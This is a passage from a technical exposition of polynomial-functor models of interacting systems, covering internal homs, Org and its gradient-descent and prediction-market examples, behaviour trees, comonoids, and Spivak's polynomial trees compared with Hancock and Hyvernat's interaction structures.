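The internal hom comes with an evaluation map, a lens from [p, q] ⊗ p to q, which applies whichever connection the system on [p, q] currently outputs. When that system outputs φ and the system on p outputs i, the map outputs φ₁(i) to the outside. When an input e arrives from outside, the map sends φ♯ᵢ(e) to the system on p and the pair (i, e) to the system on [p, q]. For the robot and the lamp with the sensor, evaluation is the faithful pattern, in which the image goes to the eye and the lid's position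 goes to the sensor.

A basic theorem relates the internal hom to the parallel product. Lenses from r ⊗ p to q correspond one to one with lenses from r to [p, q]. The counts agree for the plain lamp, since there are 4⁴ = 256 lenses from 4y to 4y² and also 256 ways to close the lamp and the robot together. Niu and Spivak conclude that [p, q] contains all the ways in which surroundings can affect a system on p. It contains nothing else about those surroundings, so [p, y] does not distinguish between a lamp and a window that always deliver the same images.

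### Connections with a state of their own

A changing connection from p to q is a dynamical system on [p, q], or equivalently a [p, q]-coalgebra. It has a set S of states and two functions:

- an action, which gives for each state s a lens from p to q, the connection currently in force;
- an update, which gives the next state from the current state s and the pair (i, e) that has just passed through.

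A fixed wiring is the special case of a connection with only one state, and its coalgebra is a lens.

*Building dynamic structures* (Jarvis, 2024) gives an example of a connection with two states. One component emits two values of the same type at every step, and another accepts one value of that type. The second component receives the left value in one state and the right value in the other. Jarvis leaves the update rule open. For example, the two values could be readings from two sensors, and the connection could switch whenever the sensor in use reads "no signal". When both sensors are working, the current readings do not determine which one the component receives. That depends on which sensor last failed while in use, which the connection's state records.

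*Learners' Languages* (Spivak, 2021) introduced this structure under the name Sys. Spivak compares the connection to an officer in charge of an organization, who watches what the employees produce and how the world responds, and then rearranges who reports to whom. Later papers call the structure Org. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) renames it PC, for "polynomial coalgebras".

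Org is a bicategory, which means it has arrows between arrows as well as arrows between objects. Its objects are polynomials, and its arrows from p to q are the [p, q]-coalgebras. An arrow between two coalgebras is a function between their state sets that respects actions and updates. A connection from p to q and one from q to r compose into a connection from p to r, whose states are pairs with one state from each. Its action is the composite of the two current lenses, and each original connection updates its state using the information that passes through it. Since [y, p] is the same as p, an arrow from y to p is a dynamical system with interface p.

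Any closed system built with Org could also be built without it. By the theorem about the internal hom, a connection with states S is the same as one fixed lens from Sy^S ⊗ p to q. A modeller could therefore always add the connection as one more party that displays its whole state, and wire everything together with a pattern that never changes. The advantage of Org is that a modeller can compose and compare connections before deciding which systems they will connect.

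In *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories*, Shapiro and Spivak (2022) define dynamic categories, whose arrows act as connections that can change in response to what passes through them. Each object has a polynomial, and the arrows from a to b are the states of a coalgebra on the internal hom of their two polynomials. Updating a composite arrow must give the same result as updating its parts and then composing them. Shapiro and Spivak work out two examples, gradient descent and a prediction market.

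### Gradient descent

A neural network computes an output from its input and its adjustable parameters. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Learners' Languages* builds on earlier work by Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, who described a learner by a set of parameters and three functions, which compute an output, update the parameters, and send a corrected input back to whatever supplied the input. Spivak proved that learners from a set A to a set B are the same as coalgebras on [Ay^A, By^B].

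In the version by Shapiro and Spivak, the basic interface t has one position for each real number, and its directions are feedback values, which are also real numbers. A connection from m copies of t to n copies of t turns m numbers into n numbers and carries feedback the other way. Its state is a triple (M, f, p), where

- M is the number of parameters;
- f is a differentiable function that takes M parameters and m inputs to n outputs;
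- p is the list of current parameter values (the letter does not stand for a polynomial here).

One step runs as follows.

1. The inputs x arrive, and the connection shows f(p, x).
2. Feedback y arrives from outside. One can think of it as the correct output minus the output shown.
3. The connection multiplies y by the transposed matrix of derivatives of f at (p, x). This gives one number for each parameter and one for each input.
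4. It passes the numbers for the inputs back to where the inputs came from.
5. It multiplies the numbers for the parameters by a small constant ε, the learning rate, and adds them to p.

Only p changes, while M and f stay fixed. In this model, a layer of a neural network is a connection between its input and its output, and training changes that connection.

Suppose two connections in series each multiply their input by a single parameter, which is 2 for the inner connection and 0.5 for the outer one. The learning rate is 0.01. Given the input 3, the inner connection outputs 6 and the outer one outputs 3. If the correct answer is 5, the feedback is 5 − 3 = 2. The outer connection adds 0.01 × 6 × 2 = 0.12 to its parameter, which becomes 0.62, and passes back 0.5 × 2 = 1. The inner connection adds 0.01 × 3 × 1 = 0.03 to its parameter, which becomes 2.03. Given the same input again, the pair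 would output about 3.78, which is closer to 5.

The pair can also be treated as one connection that has two parameters and multiplies its input by both. Gradient descent on this combined connection makes the same two changes, 0.12 and 0.03. Shapiro and Spivak prove that the changes always match, whether connections are in series or side by side. The result depends on passing feedback back, known as backpropagation, because otherwise the inner connection would receive no information about an error at the far end. The theorem shows that an existing training method fits the definition of a dynamic structure, so networks of learners compose like any other connections, but it doesn't provide a new training method.

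Jarvis later replaces the real numbers in this example with any setting that has a suitable notion of reverse derivative, such as ordinary polynomials with natural-number coefficients. Spivak's *Compositional Dynamics* treats learning and mechanics together, using connections that have adjustable parameters and a potential. The potential is the loss in learning and the potential energy in mechanics. If a connection stores only the current parameter values, the construction gives gradient descent. Storing their momentum as well gives the equations of motion for moving bodies. For a chain of particles joined by springs, the same diagram yields a discrete heat equation without momentum and a discrete wave equation with it.

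### A prediction market

In the prediction market of Shapiro and Spivak, several forecasters assign probabilities to the outcomes in a finite set X. Every forecaster has the same interface. A position is a probability distribution on X in which no outcome has probability zero, and a direction is the outcome that occurs. The group also has this interface, so it can act as a forecaster in a larger group.

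The state of the connection is a list of positive weights μ₁, …, μ_N that add up to 1, one for each forecaster. They represent how much the group trusts each member, or how much of the money each member holds. The action averages the members' forecasts with these weights and passes the outcome back to everyone. If forecaster i gave the probability γᵢ(x) to the outcome x that occurred, the update is

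new μᵢ = γᵢ(x)μᵢ / (γ₁(x)μ₁ + … + γ_N(x)μ_N).

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast whether it will rain, and each starts with half of the wealth.

| Round | Ana's share | Ben's share | Ana: rain | Ben: rain | Group: rain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | rain |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.50 | dry |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | … | … | … | … |

It rains in round 1. Ana's new share is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6, or two thirds, and Ben's is one third. In round 2 it stays dry, as Ben expected, and Ben overtakes Ana.

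The shares behave like money in a betting market where the group's forecast sets the price. In round 1, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains costs 0.60. Ana bets all her wealth in proportion to her own probabilities, so she spends 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 on rain tickets. That buys two thirds of a ticket, so her share after the rain is two thirds. Economists call this strategy Kelly betting, and Shapiro and Spivak credit Scott Garrabrant with teaching them about it.

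No probability can be zero, because a forecaster who gave zero to an outcome that then occurred would lose everything and could never recover. If all forecasters did so, the formula would divide by zero.

Shapiro and Spivak prove that updating shares through nested groups gives the same result as updating them in a single market. Let Ana and Ben, with equal shares, form a team that holds 0.6 of a larger market, and let Cleo hold the other 0.4. In round 1 the team's forecast for rain is 0.6, and Cleo's is 0.3. After it rains, the team's share rises to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, and Cleo's falls to 0.25. Within the team, Ana now has two thirds and Ben one third, so their shares of the whole market are 0.5 and 0.25. All three would have ended up with the same shares if they had traded directly, starting from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. An outsider therefore doesn't need to know whether a forecaster is one person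 or a whole market.

As with gradient descent, the update formula was already known. It has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the shares in place of prior probabilities. Shapiro and Spivak add a proof that the formula is compatible with nesting.

### What stays fixed

In both examples the connection changes at every step, but the parties it connects keep the interfaces they started with. Ben's share can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so Ben never leaves the market. Nobody new can join the market either, and nobody can begin to forecast snow if snow is not in X. A network in training adjusts its parameters but cannot gain an input.

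Each party in Org keeps its own polynomial fixed. The polynomial need not be a monomial, so a robot can open and close its eyelid, but it cannot grow a second eye. OrgTr, Spivak's extension of Org to polynomial trees, allows a party's polynomial to change.

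## What happens when such a system runs for many steps?

When a dependent dynamical system runs for many steps, each step after the first starts from the state the previous step produced. We get the interface for the whole run by repeatedly substituting the one-step interface's polynomial into itself.

### Plans for several rounds

The composition product p ◁ q is the result of replacing the variable y in p with q. Substituting y + 1 into y², for example, gives (y + 1)² = y² + 2y + 1. In general,

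p ◁ q = Σ y^(Σ q[j(a)]), where the outer sum has one term for each position i of p and each function j from p[i] to q(1), and the inner sum runs over the directions a in p[i].

A position of p ◁ q is a position i of p together with a choice of a position of q for each direction at i. A direction of p ◁ q at that position is a direction at i followed by a direction at the position of q chosen for it. Niu and Spivak compare these positions to strategies in game theory, where a player makes a move and decides in advance how to answer each possible reply.

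For the robot with the eyelid, p is y⁴ + y, and

p ◁ p = (y⁴ + y)⁴ + (y⁴ + y) = y¹⁶ + 4y¹³ + 6y¹⁰ + 4y⁷ + 2y⁴ + y.

This polynomial has 18 terms, one for each two-round plan. A plan that starts with the lid open specifies whether the lid will be open or closed after each of the four images, which gives 2⁴ = 16 plans. A plan that starts with the lid closed specifies only whether the lid will be open or closed after the tick, which gives 2 more. Each term's exponent is the number of pairs of inputs that the robot could receive under that plan. In the state "watching", the robot's plan is to start with the lid open, close it after a glare and leave it open after any other image, so it can receive 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 pairs of inputs.

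A three-round plan consists of a lid position and a two-round plan for each input, so there are 18⁴ + 18 of them. The number of plans grows faster on the fixed interface 2y⁴.

| Rounds | Plans on {open}y⁴ + {closed}y | Plans on 2y⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 32 |
| 3 | 104,994 | 2,097,152 |

Unlike the parallel product, the composition product depends on the order of its factors. For example, if 4y is the interface of the plain lamp from before, the product 4y ◁ p has 4 × 2 = 8 positions, each an image followed by a lid position. The product p ◁ 4y has 4⁴ + 4 = 260 positions, because the choice of image can depend on what the eye has just received.

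A system can also have a composite interface from the start. Niu and Spivak give the example of cascading menus, where choosing an option from one menu opens a second. The system updates its state only after the user has chosen from both.

### Matching next states with current ones

To run a system for two steps, we have to compose both the system and its interface with themselves. A system is a lens from Sy^S to p, so two copies of it give a lens from Sy^S ◁ Sy^S to p ◁ p. But Sy^S ◁ Sy^S has too many positions. Each consists of a state and a function from S to S that maps the state the system moves to after the first step to the state it starts the second step from. A robot with three states has 3 × 3³ = 81 such positions, and only the three with the identity function describe it correctly. In some of the others, the robot moves to "resting" and then continues as if it were in "tracking".

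To run a system with states S and interface p for two steps, Niu and Spivak use a transition lens from Sy^S to Sy^S ◁ Sy^S. The lens sends each state s to the pair of s and the identity function, and it sends two successive states back to the second. Composing the lens with two copies of the system gives a new system with the same states and the interface p ◁ p. One step of the new system equals two steps of the old one. The same construction works for any number of steps.

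Their example is a system without inputs that outputs the decimal digits of 1/7 with a zero before each one: 0, 1, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0, 8, and so on. Running it two steps at a time gives the pairs (0, 1), (0, 4), (0, 2), (0, 8), and so on. A lens that keeps only the second member of each pair then removes the zeros.

### Behaviour trees

Deleting the last round of a three-round plan leaves a two-round plan. A behaviour tree is an infinite sequence of plans, one for each number of rounds, in which each plan extends the previous one. In category theory, the set of these sequences is the limit of the sets of finite plans. A behaviour tree can also be drawn with a position at each node and one branch for each direction at that position. All these positions belong to one fixed polynomial, whereas each node of a polynomial tree holds a whole interface.

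The number of trees depends on the polynomial:

- If p = y^A for a nonempty set A, there is only one tree, because every node shows the same position.
- If p = {go}y + {stop}, there is one tree for each number of times that "go" can appear before "stop", and one in which "go" repeats forever.
- If p = By^A, a tree assigns an output in B to every finite sequence of inputs from A.

The eyelid robot has uncountably many trees. There are only countably many robots with finitely many states, if we ignore the names of the states, so most trees do not describe the behaviour of any such robot.

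The trees are the states of a dynamical system on p. A tree shows the position at its root, and a direction d takes it to the subtree at the end of branch d. We compare other systems with this one using maps. A map from a system with states S to a system with states T is a function f from S to T such that, for every state s in S, s and f(s) show the same position, and if d takes s to s′, then d takes f(s) to f(s′).

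Every system has exactly one such map to the system of trees. It sends each state to the record of what the system would show after every possible sequence of inputs. The map is unique because the tree f(s) must have the position of s at its root. If d takes s to s′, the subtree at branch d must be f(s′), with the position of s′ at its root. Repeating this argument determines every node, since each node is finitely many branches from the root. This property is why the system of trees is called the terminal coalgebra of p.

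### When two systems look the same

If two states have the same tree, no outsider can tell them apart through the interface. If their trees differ, an outsider can tell them apart by giving the system the inputs on the path to a node where the trees differ.

The robot whose camera can fail has four states, three of which show an open lid. Only "watching" closes the lid after a glare, so its two-round plan differs from the others. "Tracking" and "dead" have the same two-round plan, in which the lid is open now and stays open whatever the next image is. They differ only in the third round, so the earlier test for a failed camera needs two images, a wall and then a glare.

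The robot with the dead camera needs only one state, while a robot that remembers every image it has received but never closes its lid needs infinitely many. Both have the tree with "open" at every node, so no sequence of images can distinguish them. A technician who can read the second robot's memory interacts with it through a larger interface, and the two robots have different trees on that interface.

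A single run follows only one branch at each node of the behaviour tree. The tree also records what the robot would have done after every other input, which no one can observe in that run.

### Stating properties of behaviour

Behaviour trees also provide a way to state properties of systems. In *Learners' Languages*, Spivak shows that the p-coalgebras and the maps between them form a topos, a kind of category with its own internal logic. The proof groups a system's states by their behaviour trees. A system can then be described as a set of states for each tree, together with functions that give the next state for each input. Categories built from such families of sets and functions are known to be toposes.

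In this logic, a proposition about behaviour is a set of trees that contains every subtree of each of its members. Once such a property holds, it continues to hold whatever inputs arrive. One example is "whenever the lid is closed, it opens at the next tick", which is true of all the eyelid robots described so far.

"The lid is open now" is not a proposition in this sense, because the lid may close at the next step. "Some sequence of images would make the robot close its lid" is not one either. This statement is true when the robot is in "tracking", but a glare can move the robot to "dead", where the statement is false.

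The usual logical connectives are available, but "not" is stronger than usual. A tree satisfies "not P" only if neither the tree nor any of its subtrees satisfies P. Let P be "the lid never closes". The robot in "tracking" does not satisfy P, since it can still close its lid. It does not satisfy "not P" either, because it could reach "dead", where P holds. The law that every statement is either true or false therefore fails in this logic.

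Spivak's main example is gradient descent, where the interface is an internal hom. The proposition specifies which connections a learner may use and how it must change them after each input and correction. He leaves developing a richer language for such properties to future work.

### State systems as categories

The transition lens is part of a more general structure. A comonoid for the composition product is a polynomial c with two lenses:

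- a lens from c to y, which selects one direction at each position to represent doing nothing;
- a lens from c to c ◁ c, which says to which position each direction leads and combines two successive directions into one.

Doing nothing before or after a direction must leave that direction unchanged, and three successive directions must combine to the same result however they are grouped. These are the rules for identity arrows and composition in a category. In 2016 Danel Ahman and Tarmo Uustalu proved that the comonoids for the composition product are exactly the small categories, those whose objects and arrows form sets. The positions are the objects, and the directions at a position are the arrows that start there. Niu and Spivak call this result "truly shocking", since the definition of a polynomial doesn't involve categories.

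The comonoid Sy^S corresponds to the category that has exactly one arrow from each state to every state. An arrow in this category records only where a run started and ended. In his 2020 paper, Spivak therefore allows the state system to be any comonoid, so that an arrow can also record what happened in between.

Suppose we want to know how many glares the eyelid robot has received. We keep its three states as objects, but now let there be one arrow from s to s′ for each natural number. Composing arrows adds their numbers, and the identity arrows have the number 0. Each step contributes an arrow with the number 1 if the input was a glare and 0 otherwise. Compare two runs of the three-state robot:

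| Inputs | Start | End | Arrow in Sy^S | Arrow with a count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glare | watching | resting | watching → resting | watching → resting, 1 |
| person, glare, wall, glare | watching | resting | watching → resting | watching → resting, 2 |

The ordinary state system gives the same arrow for both runs, but the new one distinguishes them. We could keep the full history by using lists of inputs instead of numbers.

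The record in the arrows is useful to someone who analyses the run, but the robot cannot use it, because what it does next depends only on the object it has reached, which is "resting" in both cases. For the robot to behave differently after its second glare, its state must include the count.

A comonoid can also rule out transitions. Niu and Spivak describe one with the polynomial y² + y, whose category has two objects and one non-identity arrow, from the first to the second. If the first object stands for a working camera and the second for a broken one, the camera can break but no choice of dynamics can repair it. With Sy², every state is reachable from every other, so only the update function could make the damage permanent.

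Retrofunctors are the maps between comonoids, and they send objects forward and arrows backward. The behaviour trees of p are the objects of a category whose arrows are finite paths through the trees. A system on p is the same thing as a retrofunctor into this category, and that retrofunctor describes the system's runs of every length.

### Other kinds of time

These systems all change in discrete steps, but physical systems often change continuously. Smithe extends the definition to other kinds of time in *Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces*, which he describes as an early draft. He represents time by a monoid, a set of durations with an addition and a zero. The natural numbers give discrete time, and the real numbers give continuous time.

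For a closed system, which has no inputs, there is a function ϑ(t) from states to states for each duration t. These functions must satisfy the flow condition:

ϑ(0) leaves every state unchanged, and ϑ(s + t) = ϑ(s) ∘ ϑ(t).

For example, suppose a cup of tea loses half its excess heat every ten minutes. After ten minutes, half of the excess heat remains. After another twenty minutes, a quarter of that half remains, which is one eighth of the original amount. Treating the thirty minutes as a single interval gives the same result.

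Smithe turns an open system into a closed one by choosing one direction at each position, which fixes how the surroundings respond. He requires the resulting closed system to satisfy the flow condition for every such choice. His continuous examples come from differential equations of the form dx/dt = f(x, a), where x is the state, g(x) is the position it shows, and a must be one of the directions at g(x).

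This definition is awkward for systems that change position during an interval, because the update for the whole interval takes a single direction. A system that passes through two positions can receive a different input at each, and its final state may depend on both. In discrete time, a modeller can avoid this problem by defining one step of the system and repeating it with a new input each time. Smithe argues that a single step determines a discrete-time system and concludes that the category of such systems is equivalent to the category of p-coalgebras.

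### Random systems

Smithe describes randomness in two ways. In the first, a separate noise source evolves on its own, and the system responds to it deterministically. The state of the system includes the state of the noise. This covers stochastic differential equations, in which a randomly moving quantity disturbs an otherwise deterministic process. It also suits cases where one burst of interference disturbs several robots at once, since the robots can share a noise source.

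In the second, the update function returns a probability distribution over next states. In discrete time, such a system assigns each state a position and, for each direction at that position, a distribution over S. For example, a robot in "watching" could respond to a glare by moving to "resting" with probability 0.9 and staying in "watching" with probability 0.1. The interface is the same as before, so a closed lid still blocks all images with certainty. If every distribution gives probability 1 to a single state, the system is an ordinary p-coalgebra.

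Smithe leaves open whether systems with a general kind of time form a topos, as p-coalgebras do, and how the internal logic of such a topos would relate to the logics computer scientists use for coalgebras. He also asks whether those logics carry over to random systems.

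## What if interaction changes the interface itself?

So far, a single polynomial has described each system's interface for the whole run. In Spivak's polynomial trees, each exchange of an output and an input selects the polynomial for the next step. The construction starts from a polynomial whose positions stand for polynomials.

### A polynomial whose positions are polynomials

Let U be a collection of set sizes, such as the finite sizes 0, 1, 2 and so on. The universe polynomial has one position for each size, and the position for size I has I directions:

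u = Σ y^I, with one term for each size I in U.

For the finite sizes, u is 1 + y + y² + y³ + ….

A position of the composition product u ◁ u consists of a position of u and, for each direction of that position, another position of u. In other words, it is a size I and a list of I further sizes. The list describes a polynomial with I terms whose exponents are the listed sizes. The eyelid robot's interface y⁴ + y corresponds to the list (4, 1), and the polynomial 0, which has no positions, corresponds to the empty list.

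To choose a direction of u ◁ u at (4, 1), we pick one of the two entries and then one of the directions it stands for. The five possible choices are the open lid with each of the four images, and the closed lid with the tick. A direction of u ◁ u is therefore a complete exchange, made up of an output and an input that the interface accepts at that output.

The finite sizes are enough for the robot, but an interface that shows real numbers needs a larger collection. Spivak allows any U that contains the size 1 and is closed under sums and products of families, so that combining two interfaces only produces sets whose sizes are in U.

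### Polynomial trees

A polynomial tree is a behaviour tree of u ◁ u, which means that every node holds a polynomial and has one branch for each exchange that this polynomial allows. Written out, a polynomial tree p consists of:

- a root polynomial, which is the current interface;
- for each position i of the root polynomial and each direction d at i, a polynomial tree rest(i, d), which describes the interface from the next step on.

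A robot's behaviour tree fixes what the robot will show and branches only on what it receives. A polynomial tree branches on both, since it describes an interface that many different robots could have. The simplest polynomial trees have the same polynomial p at every node. Spivak writes such a constant tree as p̄.

Suppose the eyelid robot can try to fit itself with a second camera. It shows "fit" while it tries, and then receives either "ok" or "fail" as input. With two cameras, it receives a pair of images whenever its lid is open, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible inputs.

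| Current interface | Exchange | Next interface |
|---|---|---|
| one camera: {open}y⁴ + {closed}y + {fit}y^{ok, fail} | (fit, ok) | two cameras |
| one camera | any of the other 6 | one camera |
| two cameras: {open}y¹⁶ + {closed}y | any of the 17 | two cameras |

The tree is infinite, with 7 nodes after one step and 59 after two, but it has only two different subtrees, so the table describes it completely. The table is a coalgebra for u ◁ u with two states, "one camera" and "two cameras". I will call these states "stages" to distinguish them from the robot's hidden states.

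The exchanges so far determine the current node, so an outsider with a full record always knows the current interface. This partly solves the problem of the camera that fails silently when a glare arrives during tracking. If a robot starts in "watching" and receives a person and then a glare, its camera has certainly failed. An outsider can work this out from the record, so a tree can give the robot the interface {open}y after those two exchanges. But this tree fits only one robot design with a known starting state. If the camera fails at random, two robots with the same record can differ in whether their cameras still work, yet the tree has to give them the same interface.

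### Logins, cells and chess

Spivak's own examples come from several fields. One is a server that at first offers "login", which can succeed or fail, and "quit", which has no response. The root polynomial is y² + 1. After a failed login the interface stays the same, and after a successful one it becomes

String·y^String + String·y^Int + 1.

The client can now send a query and receive text, send a write command and receive a numerical status code, or log out. Here positions are the client's messages and directions are the server's responses.

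In another example, a stem cell releases some level of growth factor and has three receptors, each of which detects a level of a signalling molecule. If L is the set of levels, the cell's interface is Ly^(L³). A high level at the first receptor turns the cell into a neuron with a single receptor and the interface Ly^L. A high level at the second leaves its interface unchanged. A high level at the third kills the cell, and Spivak represents its death by the polynomial 0.

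Using 0 for the dead cell causes a problem, because a system has to show a position at every step and 0 has none. Spivak notes that a system can run on a tree only if it can choose its outputs so that every interface it might reach, whatever the inputs, has at least one position. The stem cell always accepts the fatal signal, so no system can run on this tree. Replacing 0 with {dead}y fixes this by giving the dead cell one position, at which it accepts only a tick.

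Chess fits the definition well because its rules specify which moves are legal after each history. White's legal moves are the polynomial's positions, and Black's legal replies to a move are that position's directions. White has 20 possible opening moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so the root polynomial is 20y²⁰ and has 400 branches. Moves played earlier can change later interfaces. For example, moving the king removes that player's castling moves from all later interfaces, and a pawn that reaches the last rank turns into a piece with different moves.

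### Maps between trees

A map from a tree p to a tree q consists of a lens between the two root polynomials and, for each exchange that can pass through this lens, a map between the two subtrees that the exchange selects. To make this precise, Spivak first defines maps that cover only n steps. There is exactly one map for zero steps, and the maps for n + 1 steps from p to q are the elements of

Π_i Σ_j Π_e Σ_d Maps_n(p.rest(i, d), q.rest(j, e)).

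In the formula, i ranges over the positions of p's root and j over those of q's root, while e is a direction at j and d is a direction at i. For each position i, we choose a position j to show in its place. For each input e that may then arrive, we choose the input d to pass back. The interfaces then become rest(i, d) and rest(j, e), and a map for n steps between them covers the remaining steps. A full map is an infinite sequence of these finite maps in which each one extends the one before.

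Suppose the robot that can fit a second camera sits inside a casing whose outer interface is always {open}y⁴ + {closed}y. While the robot has one camera, the casing shows the lid as it is and passes images through. When the robot shows "fit", the casing shows "closed" and must turn the tick from outside into "ok" or "fail". If it returns "fail", the robot still has one camera and the same lens can be used again. If it returns "ok", the map needs a new lens, because the open robot now takes a pair of images. The casing could send the outside image to both cameras. The choice between "ok" and "fail" can differ from node to node, so a map can make the robot's first attempt fail and its second succeed.

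Spivak builds an organ from stem cells in the same way. Three cells side by side have the interface L³y^(L⁹), with nine receptors in all, and the organ has the constant interface Ly^L. The root lens combines the three outputs into one level and distributes the outside signal over the nine receptors. After one cell becomes a neuron, seven receptors remain, and the map supplies a lens for seven. If a cell dies and its interface becomes 0, the parallel product of the three interfaces is also 0, which leaves the other two cells without any outputs. If the dead cell's interface is {dead}y instead, the other two continue as before.

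Maps can also relate a restricted protocol to a fuller one. A read-only client can log in, send queries and log out, but not write. One map from its tree to the full protocol's tree sends each message to the message of the same name. Nothing in the read-only tree maps to the write command, and after each exchange the two protocols are again at matching nodes in their trees.

A map from ȳ to the chess tree chooses a move for White at each node and continues after every reply. Spivak describes this as a strategy with which White never loses. A map from the chess tree to ȳ chooses a reply to every move, so it is a strategy for Black. Both interpretations need some care because the bare tree doesn't distinguish checkmate from stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move. A modeller who cares about the result has to add positions that record it.

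### Choosing once and choosing every time

The root of the sum p + q of two trees is the sum of their root polynomials, and every exchange leads to a subtree of the tree the position came from. Spivak points out that summing two constant trees gives a different result from summing their polynomials and then forming the constant tree.

The eyelid interface is the sum of {open}y⁴ and {closed}y. On the constant tree of this sum, the robot chooses at every step whether to open its eye. If we instead add the constant trees of {open}y⁴ and {closed}y, the robot chooses only at the first step and keeps that lid position forever. The first tree allows all 104,994 of the robot's three-round plans, while the second allows only 2. Both trees have the same root polynomial, so only the later nodes determine whether the robot can change its first choice.

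Products are a similar case. Spivak's formula for maps implies that PolyTr, his category of polynomial trees, has finite products, although he remarks that it does not. The product of two trees p and q has as its root the ordinary product of their root polynomials, so a position is a pair and each direction belongs to either p or q. After a direction of p, the next tree is only the subtree of p at that direction, and likewise for q. To map a tree r into this product, we choose a position of p and a position of q for each position of r, and then treat the directions of p and q separately. These are exactly the choices that make up one map from r to p and one from r to q, as the definition of a product requires. The product of no trees is the constant tree of 1.

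Spivak objects that a direction of p moves r to a subtree about which the map to q gives no information. This rules out a product in which both interfaces remain available, but not the tree just described, which drops q at that point and so needs no further information about it. That tree is like a machine with two sockets where plugging something into one seals the other. The choice is permanent, as in a sum, but the system's surroundings make it instead of the system. Spivak also defines a way to combine a fixed polynomial with a tree so that both stay available. Inputs to the fixed part change nothing, and inputs to the tree move only the tree.

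### Connections with states

Most operations on polynomials carry over to trees. The parallel product of two trees has the parallel product of their root polynomials at its root, and each joint exchange leads to the parallel product of the two subtrees it selects. The parallel product distributes over sums. Spivak also proves that an internal hom [p, q] exists, so that maps from r ⊗ p to q correspond one to one with maps from r to [p, q]. We can picture [p, q] as a tree that has the internal hom of the two root polynomials at its root and in which each exchange leads to the internal hom of the next two subtrees.

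Every lens between two polynomials gives a map between their constant trees, which applies the lens at every node. There are many more maps than lenses, because a map can use a different lens at each step. For example, a lens from the eyelid robot's interface to y is a choice of one of the four images for the open eye. A map between the constant trees makes this choice again at each step, and the choice can depend on when the lid has been open. These maps are the behaviour trees of 4y², the interface of the lamp with a sensor for the lid.

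To describe such maps compactly, Spivak defines OrgTr, which extends Org, the bicategory of connections with states of their own. An arrow of OrgTr from p to q has a set S of states and, at each node that a run can reach, a rule that assigns a lens to every state and a next state to every exchange. An arrow with a single state is the same as a map of trees. Spivak proves that every connection in Org appears in OrgTr as an arrow between constant trees that uses the same rule at every node. Between constant trees, OrgTr also contains arrows whose rules change over time.

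A system on a tree p is an arrow from ȳ to p. The set S of states is the same at every node, so a designer must give a rule for every state on every interface. If the robot has a state "mounting", in which it shows "fit", the designer must also choose what it would show in that state with two cameras, even if no run reaches that combination.

Spivak's example for OrgTr comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. One training method starts the generator on small, coarse images and later moves it to larger ones. Suppose the resolutions have N₀ < N₁ < … < N_L pixels. At resolution l, a position is an image with N_l real-valued pixels, and a direction is a gradient that gives feedback for each pixel. If the gradient is large, the generator is still learning and the next interface has the same resolution.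 If it is below a threshold, the next interface has N_(l+1) pixels. At the highest resolution, the tree is constant, so the interface no longer changes.

The generator is an arrow from a constant tree, which supplies k random numbers at each step, to this growing tree. The discriminator is an arrow from the growing tree to a constant tree with a single real number as output. Their composite runs from one fixed interface to another, with the change in resolution hidden inside it. Existing practice changes the resolution on a fixed schedule, which corresponds to a tree where all exchanges at a node lead to the same next interface. Spivak suggests that changing it based on the gradient could save computation, but calls the example speculative and has not implemented it. The generator's state set must also contain, from the start, all the parameters it will need at the highest resolution.

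The gradient descent and prediction market examples in Org are families of connections that compose consistently with each other. Spivak leaves the search for comparable families in OrgTr to future work.

### Reducing a tree to a sum

For a single system, a polynomial tree adds less than it may seem to. We can add up the polynomials at all its nodes and let the system run on the result, which is an ordinary polynomial. A state of the new system is a pair of a node and a state of the old one, and a position is a pair of a node and a position at that node. If the system's rule depends only on the stage, we can use stages instead of nodes. For the robot with the optional camera, the sum is

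{one, open}y⁴ + {one, closed}y + {one, fit}y² + {two, open}y¹⁶ + {two, closed}y.

Every system on the tree becomes a dependent dynamical system on this polynomial. The converse fails, because a system on the sum could gain a second camera by looking at a door. To recover the tree, we have to add a rule that the next summand is "two" after (one, fit, ok) or after any exchange at stage two, and "one" otherwise.

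This rule excludes many systems. For example, suppose a robot has two states in the one-camera stage and one in the two-camera stage. Without the rule, the sum allows 3⁴ + 3 + 3² = 93 possibilities for each one-camera state and 3¹⁶ + 3 for the two-camera state, which gives about 372 billion systems. With the rule, each one-camera state has 2⁴ + 2 + 2 = 20 possibilities and the two-camera state has 2, which gives 800 systems.

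The tree thus adds types to histories, so a sequence of exchanges is valid only if each exchange belongs to the interface that the previous exchanges selected. The sum allows a robot with two cameras to show "fit" at the next step, but no branch of the tree contains that sequence.

Types matter more for maps. A lens out of the sum must handle all five positions at every moment, including the two-camera positions while the robot has one camera. A lens between two sums also doesn't keep the two sides synchronized. It could translate a logged-in client's query into a login attempt, even though the server no longer offers "login". A map of trees rules this out because each lens connects only the two interfaces that are current after the same exchanges.

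### Indexed containers

Computer scientists had worked with the same structure for decades. In *Programming Interfaces and Basic Topology*, Hancock and Hyvernat (2009) describe a programming interface by a set S of states, a set A(s) of commands for each state s, a set D(s, a) of responses to each command a, and a next state for each response. They call this an interaction structure. One of their examples is a cash machine. Its state is the customer's balance, a command is a request to withdraw money, and one possible response is "service unavailable".

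If we read commands as positions and responses as directions, an interaction structure is a coalgebra for u ◁ u, provided that the sizes of its sets are in U. Unrolling these structures from a starting state gives polynomial trees. Hancock and Hyvernat stress that S contains states of the interface, since the device behind it may have a complicated internal state that users don't need to understand. They add that anyone can compute the interface's current state from its starting state and a complete record of commands and responses.

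The maps are similar too. Hancock and Hyvernat define a linear simulation as one where, for every high-level command, there is a low-level command such that, for every response to the low-level command, there is a response to the high-level one that lets the simulation continue from the resulting pair of states. Spivak's formula alternates "for every" and "there is" in the same way. Hancock and Hyvernat also define a parallel product and a matching internal hom. Spivak's paper cites neither this work nor the literature on indexed containers. Its main addition to them is the connection with Org.

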